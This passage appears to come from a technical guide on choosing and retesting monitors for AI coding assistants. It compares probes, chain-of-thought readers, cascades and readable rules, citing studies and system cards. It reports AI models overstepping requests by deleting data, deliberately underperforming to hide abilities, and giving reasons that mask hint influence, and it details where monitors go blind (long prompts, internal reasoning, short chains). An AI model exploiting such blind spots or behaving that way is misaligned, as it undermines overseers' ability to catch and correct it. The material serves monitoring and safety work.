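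The test works for any kind of technique. The monitor can read an importance map, a chain of thought, a probe score or an oracle's answer, and the gain in detection is in the same unit each time. The test thus puts different techniques on a common scale, which comprehensiveness, hint tests and circuit recovery do not.

Each version of the monitor should have only the information it would have in production. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) compares a probe with a language model that reads the chain of thought, but the language model also received a description of how the researchers had inserted the hint. A production monitor would rarely have information about what had influenced the assistant, so its recall could be lower than in such a test.

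### A standard score for monitorability

Guan and colleagues proposed a widely used score in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). Other researchers have since adopted it, including *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which gives the formula as

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

A perfect monitor scores 1, and a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. A monitor that flags half the cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a score of 0.25 is no better than guessing.

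Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how to compute the score for behaviours that a change to the prompt can trigger. The AI company used the procedure on Beam, its first open-weight model:

1. Collect 30 responses to the prompt with the change and 30 without it.
2. Set aside 18 of each to check whether the change has an effect.
3. Keep the question only if the behaviour is more common with the change by at least 1.96 standard errors.
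4. Compute the score from the remaining 12 of each, leaving out the question if the effect disappears.

Suppose 12 of the 18 responses show the behaviour with the change and 4 of 18 show it without. The difference is 0.44, which is more than 1.96 standard errors (about 0.30), so the question is kept. If only 8 of 18 showed it with the change, the difference would be 0.22, which is less than 1.96 standard errors, and the question would be removed.

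Separate responses are necessary because some questions pass step 3 by luck. Their effects look larger than they are, so scoring the monitor on the same responses would penalise it for missing influence that was not there. The filter also limits the score to behaviours that a change to the prompt makes much more common, so the score is weak evidence of how well the monitor detects an overstep that the assistant commits once in 10,000 requests.

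Reflection AI used a fixed frontier model as the monitor and compared Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, another open-weight model, at similar output lengths, since longer outputs are often easier to monitor. When the models adopted an answer because an authority supposedly endorsed it, Beam scored about 0.90 and GLM-5.3-Flash 0.5 to 0.6. Both scored low when they changed an ethical judgement to agree with the user. The monitor was also good at detecting when Beam deliberately gave wrong answers to hide its abilities, but GLM-5.3-Flash did this too rarely to be scored.

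These are a developer's results for its own model, but they show why a single average would summarise them poorly. The two models' averages would cover different behaviours, and averaging could hide a low score for agreeing with the user behind a high one for deferring to authority. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports an overall g-mean² that averages the tasks within each category, then averages across categories. A team that cares about one behaviour should look at the score for that behaviour.

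Other monitorability scores can ignore false alarms. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tests whether a monitor notices when a cue in the prompt led the model to a correct answer. If the cue raises the share of correct answers from 20% to 80%, at least 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 75% of the correct answers given with the cue are due to it. A monitor that flags 60% of these correct answers then scores 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8. The maximum score is 1, and a monitor can reach it by flagging every answer.

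Wang and colleagues compare monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. The gain from the reasoning is the difference in score between monitors that see everything and those that see only the actions. They applied this comparison to models that can pass text through the same layers more times before producing each word. On three of their eight tasks, extra passes substantially lowered the score for monitors that saw only the actions but hardly changed it for those that saw only the reasoning. The value of an explanation can therefore change because the rest of the evidence has become less informative.

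### Why averages hide rare harm

Even when a team scores the right property, averaging the scores can obscure how a technique performs on the important cases. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the team has scored two techniques from 0 to 1 on how well their explanations reveal what the assistant is doing.

| Technique | Ordinary requests | Harmful requests | Average over all requests |
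|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.8999 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.7500 |

A's average is 0.9999 × 0.90 + 0.0001 × 0.20, or about 0.8999. This is well above B's average, although B is far better on the requests the monitor exists to catch. Even if A scored 0 on harmful requests, its average would still round to 0.8999. B would overtake A only if more than about 21% of requests were harmful.

The team needs to gather harmful cases deliberately, from past incidents or staged tests, and report the score on them separately, because collecting more ordinary traffic would add very few. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no harmful requests (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905).

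*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations, before it replied, whether the reply would be harmful. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Probes trained on the models' own responses scored 93% to 97% across seven models when they kept the strongest signals from the whole text. Language models that judged the chains of thought scored 66% to 88% on the same test set.

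The chain of thought looked safe but the reply was harmful in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. A probe would be most useful in these cases, because a monitor that reads the text has little evidence to use. The probes caught only about 40% of them at a false positive rate of 5%. A team that saw only the AUROC might expect the probes to catch far more of these cases than they did.

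### Counting the alerts

The team also needs to convert recall and the false positive rate into numbers of alerts. Suppose its assistant handles a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and the team can choose between two monitors.

| | Sensitive monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 70 |
| False alerts | 9,999 | 100 |
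| Share of alerts that are genuine | 0.9% | 41% |
| g-mean² | 0.94 | 0.70 |

The sensitive monitor has the higher g-mean² because the difference between the two false positive rates barely changes the score. The rates contribute factors of 0.99 and 0.9999, although the first produces a hundred times as many false alerts as the second.

If the team's engineers can review 200 alerts, they can check all 170 from the strict monitor and find 70 harmful requests. If they instead checked 200 of the sensitive monitor's 10,094 alerts at random, they would find about two. They would do better by starting with the highest-scoring alerts, but this amounts to using a stricter threshold.

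The sensitive monitor could still be the better choice if an alert only makes the assistant look for another way to do the task. It catches 25 more harmful requests but raises 9,899 more false alerts, or about 396 for each extra harmful request it catches. That may be worthwhile if the harm is a deleted customer database and each false alert causes a delay of a few seconds.

Before running the with-and-without test, the team should therefore decide what false positive rate it can handle, and then measure the gain at that rate. An explanation that adds 8 points of recall at a false positive rate of 1% may add nothing at 0.01%, where only the highest scores trigger an alert.

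Measuring such a low rate requires many harmless requests. If a monitor raises no false alerts on 10,000 of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, or 300 false alerts in a million requests. To avoid labelling every request, the team can run both versions of the monitor on 100,000 recent requests and check only the ones they flag, because nearly all the rest are harmless. At a rate of 0.01%, each version would raise about ten false alerts, which is enough for a rough estimate.

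## Choosing techniques for production monitoring

A team that can measure how much an explanation adds to detection can choose between techniques in six steps:

1. Name the target behaviour and the action that an alert triggers.
2. Discard techniques that need access the team lacks or take longer than the action allows.
3. Compare the recall of the remaining candidates at the false positive rate that reviewers can afford.
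4. Repeat the comparison under conditions unlike those in development, and report the worst result as well as the mean.
5. Compare the cost of running each candidate on real traffic.
6. Check whether the candidates miss the same cases.

None of the steps uses a technique's average faithfulness score, but the team needs to check faithfulness if a person will act on the reasons a technique gives.

### The behaviour, the action and the access

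For the coding assistant, "does something the user did not want" is too vague, because two people labelling the same command would often disagree. "Deletes or overwrites something outside what the user asked it to change" is easier to label.

How long a monitor can take depends on what its alerts trigger. If an alert blocks the command, the monitor has to finish before the command runs, perhaps within a second. If an alert adds the session to a queue for the next morning, the monitor can run overnight, but every false alarm takes up an engineer's time.

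| What the monitor uses | What it needs | Fast enough to block a command? | Usable overnight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and command | Text | Yes | Yes |
| Request, command and chain of thought | Text, if the provider releases it | Yes | Yes |
| Self-explanation written after the command | Another call to the model | No | Yes |
| Importance map made by removing words | One run of the model per word | No | For selected sessions |
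| Probe score | Activations | Yes | Yes |
| Activation oracle's answer | Activations and a second model | Probably not | For selected sessions |

A team that rents its model also can't use the techniques in the last two rows. Ruling out unusable techniques requires no labelled cases, so it should come before any testing.

### Where faithfulness enters

When only the alert matters, faithfulness is secondary evidence. A probe can be a good monitor even if it detects a trace that the assistant never uses. If two probes have similar recall, the team might prefer the one whose direction affects the assistant's behaviour, since the other may depend on a coincidence in the training examples. That argument is plausible, but it doesn't replace testing the probes under new conditions.

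An explanation must be faithful if someone will act on it. Suppose an alert attributes an assistant's deletion of branches to a line in the project's notes, and an engineer removes the line. If the line wasn't the cause, the assistant may delete more branches while the engineer believes the problem is solved. The team should therefore test the explanation before anyone relies on it, by changing the stated cause and rerunning the request. A good average on a benchmark is not enough, because the engineer acts on one explanation at a time.

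The team also has to decide whether it needs to explain why the assistant ran the command or why the monitor raised an alert. A faithful explanation of one may give no information about the other.

### Recall under shifted conditions

The with-and-without test gives the recall comparison for step 3, at a false positive rate that the team derives from its reviewers' time. However, a threshold will only produce that rate on traffic similar to the traffic used to set it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a detector can look well calibrated on curated harmless prompts but have a very different false positive rate on real conversations. The team should therefore set the threshold on its own recent traffic. It should also expect to revisit the threshold, because *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that model updates can change the false positive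 rate even when AUROC barely changes.

A single score can also hide opposite failures. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions in material that a model reads. One detector, built on a small language model, missed far more attacks when the material was code. Another, which weights words by how distinctive they are, kept its recall (the share of attacks it catches) on code but raised many more false alarms on legal text. Neither problem was visible in the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alerts that are genuine. A coding team that relied on F1 could easily have picked the detector that misses more attacks in code.

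Chrabąszcz and colleagues found a larger drop when they moved their probes to a new collection of harmful requests. Across seven models, the mean AUROC was about 92% on test data from the original collection and 66% on the new one. The worst probe fell from 86% to 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They then kept that probe and trained a small second classifier on how its score changed over the text, using labelled examples from the new collection. This raised the AUROC to 93%, which shows that the activations contained information missing from the original probe's final score.

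### The Gemini probe study

In a January 2026 Google DeepMind study, Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They built shifted conditions into the test data from the start.

| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless security conversations | Yes | No | Yes |
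| Long ordinary prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Short attack requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conversations that turn into attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long prompts containing an attack request | No | No | Yes |
| Disguised attack requests (two sets) | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appears in more than one split, and even the ordinary prompts differ in source and topic. The ordinary training prompts came from one Google product and the rest from another. The validation prompts excluded coding, while the test prompts were all about coding. The training set was small, with 3,175 examples, of which only 41 were conversations that turn into attacks.

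To set each probe's threshold, the researchers minimised a weighted error on the validation data:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

The missed attack rate has a weight of 5, the false alarm rate on harmless security prompts has a weight of 2, and the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts has a weight of 50. The last weight is high because real attacks are rare and the researchers wanted almost no false alarms in ordinary use.

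#### The failure on long inputs

The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code from public repositories. The basic probe averages its score over every token, so a short attack in a long prompt barely changes the score. Suppose 20 tokens of an attack score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any average above 0. In a 40-token prompt, the average is (100 − 20) ÷ 40 = 2, and the probe raises an alert. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is almost exactly −1, as it would be for a harmless prompt, and the probe misses the attack.

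The averaging probe missed 99.1% of the long attacks. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, still missed 87.9%. Kramár and colleagues then tried using only the highest-scoring tokens, which prevents the other tokens from diluting the score. But among a million harmless tokens, a few are likely to score highly by chance. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82.1% of the long harmless prompts.

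Their repair was a compromise between averaging and taking the maximum. The probe slides a window of ten tokens along the text, takes a weighted average within each window, and uses the highest average as its score:

v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ ÷ Σ αⱼ, summed over the ten tokens ending at t

score = the highest v̄ₜ in the text

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its learned weight. The full version uses ten sets of weights in parallel. A short attack can fill a whole window, so averaging no longer dilutes it, and a single odd token usually has less influence than it would under a simple maximum. Although it had trained only on short prompts, this probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

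#### Probe against prompted classifier

The table compares some of the probes with two prompted classifiers. The weighted error also includes the test sets that have no column here.

| Monitor | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed attack conversations | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
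| Window probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Averaging probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Highest-token probe (20 sets of weights) | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 38.14% |

The window probe matched Flash on short attacks and beat it on long ones, but missed twice as many of the attack conversations. The paper claims that a variant of this probe outperformed all the language models, yet in its main results that variant has an error of 2.50%, against 2.04% for Flash. It would be fairer to say that the variant performs comparably at a tiny fraction of the cost. Some of the test sets are also small. The false alarm rates on harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that there were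 only 61 such conversations. If so, Flash's 19.7% and the window probe's 11.5% differ by five conversations.

The weighted error was designed for production, but it still hides failures that a team would want to find. It ranks the attention probe above Flash Lite, even though the probe misses nearly nine in ten long attacks. Kramár and colleagues also report results under an earlier weighting that gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. Under that weighting, the attention probe, with a new threshold, came third overall, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while missing 92.2% of long attacks. Flash fell from first place to eighth. The attention probe was among the best on ordinary benchmark datasets, where the test data resembled the training data, with a median AUROC of about 0.98. A team that tested only on such data would have had no reason to avoid it.

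The study also suggests that effort is better spent on moving to a better probe design than on trying many starting points. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best in validation. Compared with a typical starting point, this lowered the test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, whereas moving from the averaging probe to the best design lowered it by 3.9. The best designs were too close to rank. In simulated repeats of the selection, the window probe beat a design found by automated search 51% of the time.

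None of the study's monitors was reliable against attackers who adapt their requests to avoid detection. The study also covers only the prompts that users send. A coding assistant can overstep in response to an innocent request, so the team would have to train its probe on activations recorded while the assistant writes the command.

### Cascades

Kramár and colleagues tried a two-threshold cascade, in which a probe handles the clear cases and a prompted classifier, which needs more compute, handles the rest. The classifier decides only when the probe's score p is between the lower threshold τ₁ and the upper threshold τ₂.

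The search for good thresholds starts with the classifier handling every validation case. The probe then takes over cases from both ends of its score range, starting with the most extreme. Each step extends whichever end adds less error per classifier call saved. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the classifier is wrong.

The average cost per prompt is

cost = c_probe + q × c_classifier

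where q is the share of prompts that go to the classifier. Suppose a classifier call costs $0.002 and a probe score costs a ten-thousandth of that. With q = 0.08, a million prompts cost $0.20 for the probe and 80,000 × $0.002 = $160 for the classifier. The total of $160.20 compares with $2,000 for running the classifier on everything. The probe's own cost hardly matters, so the budget depends almost entirely on q.

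The study is inconsistent about q. Its main figure gives 8% for the cascade with the lowest error, an appendix gives about 3% for the same cascade, and the introduction puts the cost of a cascade at a fiftieth of the classifier's, which would make q about 2%. At $0.002 per call, these values imply a cost of $160, $60 or $40 per million prompts. Any of these would be a large saving, but the team should measure q on its own traffic, because the bill would rise to $600 if unfamiliar projects made the probe unsure about 30% of commands.

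The error is harder to predict than the cost. For their error bars, Kramár and colleagues use the approximation

cascade error ≈ (1 − q) × probe error + q × classifier error

With the window probe and Flash, this gives 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04% ≈ 2.59%. A weighted average can't be lower than both of its parts, so it can't explain how a cascade could beat both the probe and the classifier. The approximation assumes that the probe is wrong as often on clear cases as on uncertain ones, but most of its mistakes should be on the uncertain ones.

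Suppose the probe is wrong on 264 of 10,000 prompts, including 180 of the 800 it is least sure about, and the classifier is wrong on 204, including 100 of the same 800. A cascade that sends those 800 prompts to the classifier makes the probe's other 84 mistakes and the classifier's 100, for an error of 1.84%, lower than either alone. Kramár and colleagues report the error of their real cascades only in a plot, where most of the error bars overlap. Their results support the cost saving well but don't firmly establish a gain in accuracy over Flash. Using the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage did not help either, since cascades with Flash did better at every cost.

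The probe also limits a cascade's recall. If the coding assistant oversteps 100 times and the probe scores 15 of those commands below τ₁, the classifier never examines those 15, so recall cannot exceed 85%. Lowering τ₁ raises this limit but also raises q. If false blocks are very disruptive, the team can also send commands that score above τ₂ to the classifier and use the probe only to decide which commands are safe to ignore.

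### When the reasoning is not written out

Some experimental models reason in internal states instead of words, so they need less compute but leave no chain of thought to read. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested what a monitor can still detect in such models. It used versions of a small Llama model (1 billion parameters), some trained to write out their reasoning and others trained with the CODI or SIM-CoT method to keep it internal.

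The monitors had to detect when a hint had changed the model's answer. The researchers labelled each case by running the model with and without the hint, but the monitors had access only to the run with the hint. The hints gave the correct answer, so a monitor could not succeed just by looking for mistakes. The table gives AUROC on a dataset the monitors had not trained on, with the change from their training dataset in brackets.

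| Reasoning | Monitor | Mathematics | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Language model trained on the text | 0.89 (−0.03) | 0.64 (−0.04) |
| Written | Probe | 0.91 (0.00) | 0.76 (−0.05) |
| Internal (CODI) | Language model trained on the answer | 0.81 (0.00) | 0.64 (−0.14) |
| Internal (CODI) | Probe | 0.87 (−0.03) | 0.74 (−0.17) |
| Internal (SIM-CoT) | Language model trained on the answer | 0.78 (−0.03) | 0.62 (−0.17) |
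| Internal (SIM-CoT) | Probe | 0.85 (−0.05) | 0.53 (−0.25) |

Written reasoning clearly helped text monitors in mathematics, because the model's working often showed the hint's influence. When a hint had changed the answer, the answer contradicted the last step of the working 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On everyday questions, where the model could write plausible support for whatever the hint suggested, the figures were 26% and 7%. To test this explanation, Ferreira and colleagues paired the hint-driven answers with reasoning from other questions, which forced a mismatch. The text monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

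They also converted the internal states back into words. In mathematics, a monitor trained on these words did about as well as one that read written reasoning. On everyday questions, the words were nearly useless, and one converter produced the same phrase about "people" for almost every input.

A team with access to activations can therefore still partly monitor a model that does not write out its reasoning. The average over tasks would overstate this ability, though, because the SIM-CoT probe fell almost to chance on unfamiliar everyday questions. The study is also weak evidence about a commercial coding assistant, because it used one small model that the researchers had trained to depend on hints. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on sabotage and deception, which is closer to the team's problem. Its probes outperformed every text monitor that read only the model's actions, at a fraction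 of the cost and without using the chain of thought. But it warns that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

### Readable rules

A reviewer who receives a probe score of 0.83 has nothing to check. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, tested how much accuracy a team would lose by replacing the score with a short rule that a person can read. They build each rule from sparse autoencoder features:

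1. For each feature, record whether it is active on the last token, anywhere in the text, and at least twice.
2. Keep the yes-or-no facts whose frequency differs most between positive and negative examples.
3. Combine them with AND, OR, NOT and XOR (exactly one of two), using at most five such operations, and keep the rule that is most accurate on validation data.

If a "shared server" feature were active in 60% of oversteps and 5% of harmless commands, the difference of 0.55 would probably be large enough to include the feature in the rule. A finished rule for the coding assistant might be "deletion AND shared server AND NOT user confirmed".

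On 24 classification tasks with Google's Gemma-2-9B, the rules used an average of 3.8 features.

| Classifier | What it reads | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best activation probe for each task | One layer, last token | 83.84% |
| Classifier using all 16,384 features | One layer, last token | 81.66% |
| Readable rule | All layers and tokens | 80.49% |
| Readable rule | One layer, last token | 74.02% |

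Spanioli and David emphasise the gap of 1.17 points between the rule and the full set of features, which is small enough to be chance. However, the rule had access to far more of the model. With equal access, it trailed the full set by 7.64 points and the best probes by nearly 10. The first comparison is still relevant to a team that can read every layer, but it understates how much performance is lost by choosing a readable rule, because a probe with that access might improve too.

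The average also combines two types of task. The rules beat the full set of features by 2.57 points on 13 tasks where the label depends on what a text contains, such as spam detection, but trailed it by 5.58 points on 11 tasks that depend on how parts of a text relate to each other. An overstep is a mismatch between what the user asked for and what the command does, so the coding team's problem seems closer to the second type.

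A short rule may also be hard to understand. One rule for judging whether a passage answers a question used features labelled as intellectual property, activism, emergencies and punctuation. Spanioli and David acknowledge that some labels are vague or wrong. They did not test whether people can use the rules, and all their accuracy results come from fixed benchmarks.

Even a perfectly labelled rule would explain only why the monitor raised an alert. The rule shows exactly how the monitor reached that decision, which is useful for finding out why a harmless command triggered an alert. But the assistant may have run the command for reasons that are not in the rule.

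### The procedure applied to the coding assistant

Suppose the team runs its own model, and an alert blocks the command. Three candidates pass the first two steps. The team gathers 300 oversteps, 100 from each of three conditions, and sets every candidate to a false positive rate of 0.1% in each condition. All the numbers are invented.

| What the monitor reads | Familiar projects | Unfamiliar projects | Long sessions | Mean recall | Worst recall |
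|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and command | 72% | 68% | 64% | 68% | 64% |
| Request, command and chain of thought | 80% | 74% | 59% | 71% | 59% |
| Activations (probe) | 84% | 78% | 45% | 69% | 45% |

The monitor that also reads the chain of thought has the best average, but it does worse than the simpler text monitor in long sessions. The probe is best in two conditions and worst in the third. If the assistant does the most damage in long sessions, the text monitor is the safest single choice.

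The team can use more than one technique, so it next checks which oversteps each candidate misses. Gao's design suits this check because it compares a monitor that reads the visible history, one that reads activations, and one that uses both. Gao also makes the text monitor as strong as the available data allows, since a weak text monitor can make activations look more useful than they are.

The simple text monitor misses 96 of the 300 oversteps.

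| Second monitor | Missed by the second monitor | Missed by both | Recall if either can raise an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| With chain of thought | 87 | 78 | 74% |
| Probe | 93 | 45 | 85% |

On its own, the monitor with the chain of thought has higher recall than the probe, but it mostly misses the same cases as the simple text monitor, so the probe is the better addition to the text monitor. These figures overstate both pairs' recall at a 0.1% false positive rate, because letting either monitor raise an alert can double that rate to 0.2%. The team has to tighten the thresholds until the pair is back at 0.1%, then measure recall again on cases it did not use to adjust them.

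Running both monitors on every command costs about $2,000 per million commands at the prices above, whereas a cascade costs about $160. But a cascade would miss many oversteps in long sessions, where the probe is weak. If 10% of commands come from long sessions, the team could send all of those to the classifier and use the cascade for the rest. This would cost about $344 per million commands: $200 for the long sessions, $144 for the other commands that the cascade passes to the classifier, and less than $1 for the probe. Repairing the probe with a sliding window might make it unnecessary to handle long sessions separately, and the team could check this by repeating the same test on long sessions.

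A team that rents its model can use only the two text monitors. It could start by monitoring the request and the command, then add the chain of thought in short sessions only, provided the gain also appears on new cases.

### Techniques by job

Blocking commands is only one of the jobs for which a team might use these techniques, and the best choice depends on the job.

| Job | Try first | Evidence | What would overturn the choice |
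|---|---|---|---|
| Screening all traffic | A probe, or a small text classifier if the team has no activations | Kramár and colleagues found accuracy comparable to a prompted classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost | Too many false alarms on the team's own traffic, or low recall in a condition that matters |
| Judging flagged cases | A prompted classifier that reads the request and the command | Anthropic's monitor did worse when it also read the agent's messages and command results | Higher recall with an explanation, at the same false positive rate |
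| Investigating causes | Reruns of the assistant on many altered requests | In the AuditBench comparison, tools that generated varied prompts found more planted behaviours than activation readers did | An activation reader that finds more of the causes planted in a copy of the team's assistant |
| Giving reasons to affected people | A record of what happened, with only those causes that a rerun has confirmed | Indirect, from the credit-denial example, where the listed reasons omitted the most useful corrections | Readers who cannot use the reasons to predict or correct what happens next |

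The evidence is strongest for screening, where Google has deployed probes, and weakest for explaining why a model acted as it did. For example, if the owner of the deleted branches asks why the assistant removed them, the team can state which command the assistant ran and what the user had requested, because the logs contain both. Before attributing the deletion to the phrase "clean up", the team should rerun the request without that phrase. It should then try removing pairs of phrases, since either "clean up" or "get rid of them" might have been enough on its own to cause the deletion. If no change prevents the deletion, the team should tell the owner that it has not found the cause, even if the assistant can give a convincing explanation.

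## Retesting after deployment

The team compared the techniques on one version of the assistant, with one mix of requests and one serving setup. Any of these can change within weeks, and a drop in the monitor's recall may go unnoticed. If the monitor starts to miss oversteps, it raises fewer alerts, just as it would if the assistant had improved.

### What makes a comparison out of date

| Change | What it affects most | How the fault shows |
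|---|---|---|
| New model version | Probes and activation oracles trained on the old version; chains of thought, if the new version writes less | Scores or false positive rates shift on the same cases |
| New traffic | Probes and other monitors trained on examples | More false alarms, or misses that no alert reveals |
| Different serving setup | Probes that read text as the model writes it | Individual verdicts change while accuracy stays the same |
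| Training that changes what the model writes | Chains of thought and self-explanations | Fewer alerts but no fewer oversteps |
| New judge model | Any score that a language model assigns | Scores change on outputs that have not changed |

Feature attributions have one advantage after a model update, because the team computes each importance map on the current model. But the team still has to rescore the attribution methods for faithfulness, since their rankings often change from one model to another.

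After a model update, the team will probably want to retrain its probes and oracles. An oracle trained on the team's own model can become unable to detect that model's constant habits, so the new oracle needs testing with a planted habit too.

A monitor can start to fail when its traffic changes, even if the monitor itself stays the same. Kramár and colleagues tested an averaging probe that missed almost every attack in long prompts, so a team with a similar probe could lose recall if its users began to run longer sessions.

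A new judge can make an unchanged technique look better or worse, as Young's three classifiers did. Suppose the old judge found that 80% of the old assistant's chains of thought acknowledged a planted hint, and a new judge finds 70% for the new assistant. If the team has kept the old chains, it can run the new judge on them. If the result is 74%, the judge accounts for 6 points of the fall and the assistant for 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that safety scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because graders, datasets and policies change. It therefore lists scores for older models beside Astra's.

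### Batch size and precision

The same text can produce slightly different activations depending on how the provider runs the model. Providers run several users' requests together in a batch, whose size can depend on how busy the service is, and they choose how many digits to keep for each number. Neither choice is meant to affect the result, but computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. Graphics processors often add in a different order for different batch sizes. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 twice leaves 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds up to 1,010.

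*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, September 2026) measured how much this affects probes. The study used 768 probes, which read the activations of three open-weight models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, or text messages as spam or not. Khatri trained each probe at a batch size of 4 in one number format, then tested it at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in every usable format. The formats were float32, which keeps the most digits, and the shorter float16 and bfloat16. Some probes read the last token of the prompt, and others read the 5th, 10th or 20th token that the model generated.

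For probes that read the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points across 1,392 comparisons. Khatri also ran a subset of the probes on pairs of runs and compared the verdicts case by case. The last two columns separate cases by whether the two runs generated the same tokens at the positions checked.

| Token the probe reads | Average change in accuracy | Verdicts that changed | Same tokens | Different tokens |
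|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the prompt | 0.04 points | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated | 0.18 points | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated | 0.23 points | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated | 0.31 points | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

At the 20th token, the share of verdicts that changed was nine times the change in accuracy. 6,671 verdicts moved from negative to positive and 6,813 moved from positive to negative, so most of the changes cancelled out. A team that compared only accuracy would have missed nearly all of them.

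The probes were stable, but the text they were applied to varied between runs. A tiny difference in activations can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size produced a different token at the 20th position in 25% of cases. In float32, the same change altered no verdicts and no tokens at the positions checked.

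Such changes should therefore have little effect on a probe that reads users' requests, but more on one that reads commands as the assistant writes them. In Khatri's tasks, the correct label depends only on the prompt, so when two verdicts differ, one must be wrong. With the coding assistant, different text may mean a different command, so the new verdict may be right. The team should check whether the command changed before concluding that the probe is at fault.

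Khatri advises evaluators to compare verdicts case by case, report cases with the same text separately from those with different text, and state the serving setup with the result. For probes on generated text, Khatri recommends using software whose results don't depend on batch size, or having the model reread the finished text in a fixed setup before the probe scores it. A team that does neither should measure how often its own verdicts change.

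The results may understate the problem for a production monitor because the tasks were fairly easy and the batches were small. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because harder cases lie closer to the threshold. Recall at a 1% false positive rate changed by only 0.34 points at most, but the team may need a false positive rate much lower than 1%.

One combination failed completely because Gemma-3-4B's activations grew too large for float16, and 80% of the stored results were not valid numbers. In most programming languages, checking whether an invalid number is above a threshold returns false, so a monitor could stop raising alerts. The monitor should report an error when a score is invalid.

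### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but is harder to monitor. In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Part of that drop could come from the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour, although actions such as deleting a user's data are visible even without the model's reasoning.

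The system card reports monitorability, measured by g-mean², for monitors that read different parts of the record.

| What the monitor reads | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for longer chains |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths |

OpenAI attributes most of the fall to shorter chains of thought, which were also more often empty or nearly empty. In three of the test environments, the gap largely closed when the two models' chains were the same length. The gap remained in two others, including one on destructive actions, where a change to the prompt influenced Astra's answers but its chain of thought contained a reason that appeared independent of the change.

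The gap was especially wide at medium reasoning effort, because Astra wrote much less than Sol at that setting. A team that upgrades its model without changing the setting could therefore lose more recall than it needs to. It should test the new model at several settings and weigh any recovered recall against the cost of longer reasoning.

Only some of the higher scores for monitors that read only actions reflected real improvements. In two environments, Astra was easier to monitor because its final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In another environment, at medium effort, Astra scored higher mostly because the monitor had missed two of Sol's cases, and OpenAI does not consider the difference meaningful. A team would need to read the cases behind the scores to distinguish real improvements from differences like this one.

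OpenAI concludes that auditing needs methods beyond the chain of thought, and it is investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring. It expects actions alone to reveal many severe problems, but not subtle ones such as deliberately poor work, which can look like an honest mistake. Deleting shared branches would probably be visible in the command, so shorter chains of thought matter less to the coding team than to a team looking for concealed motives.

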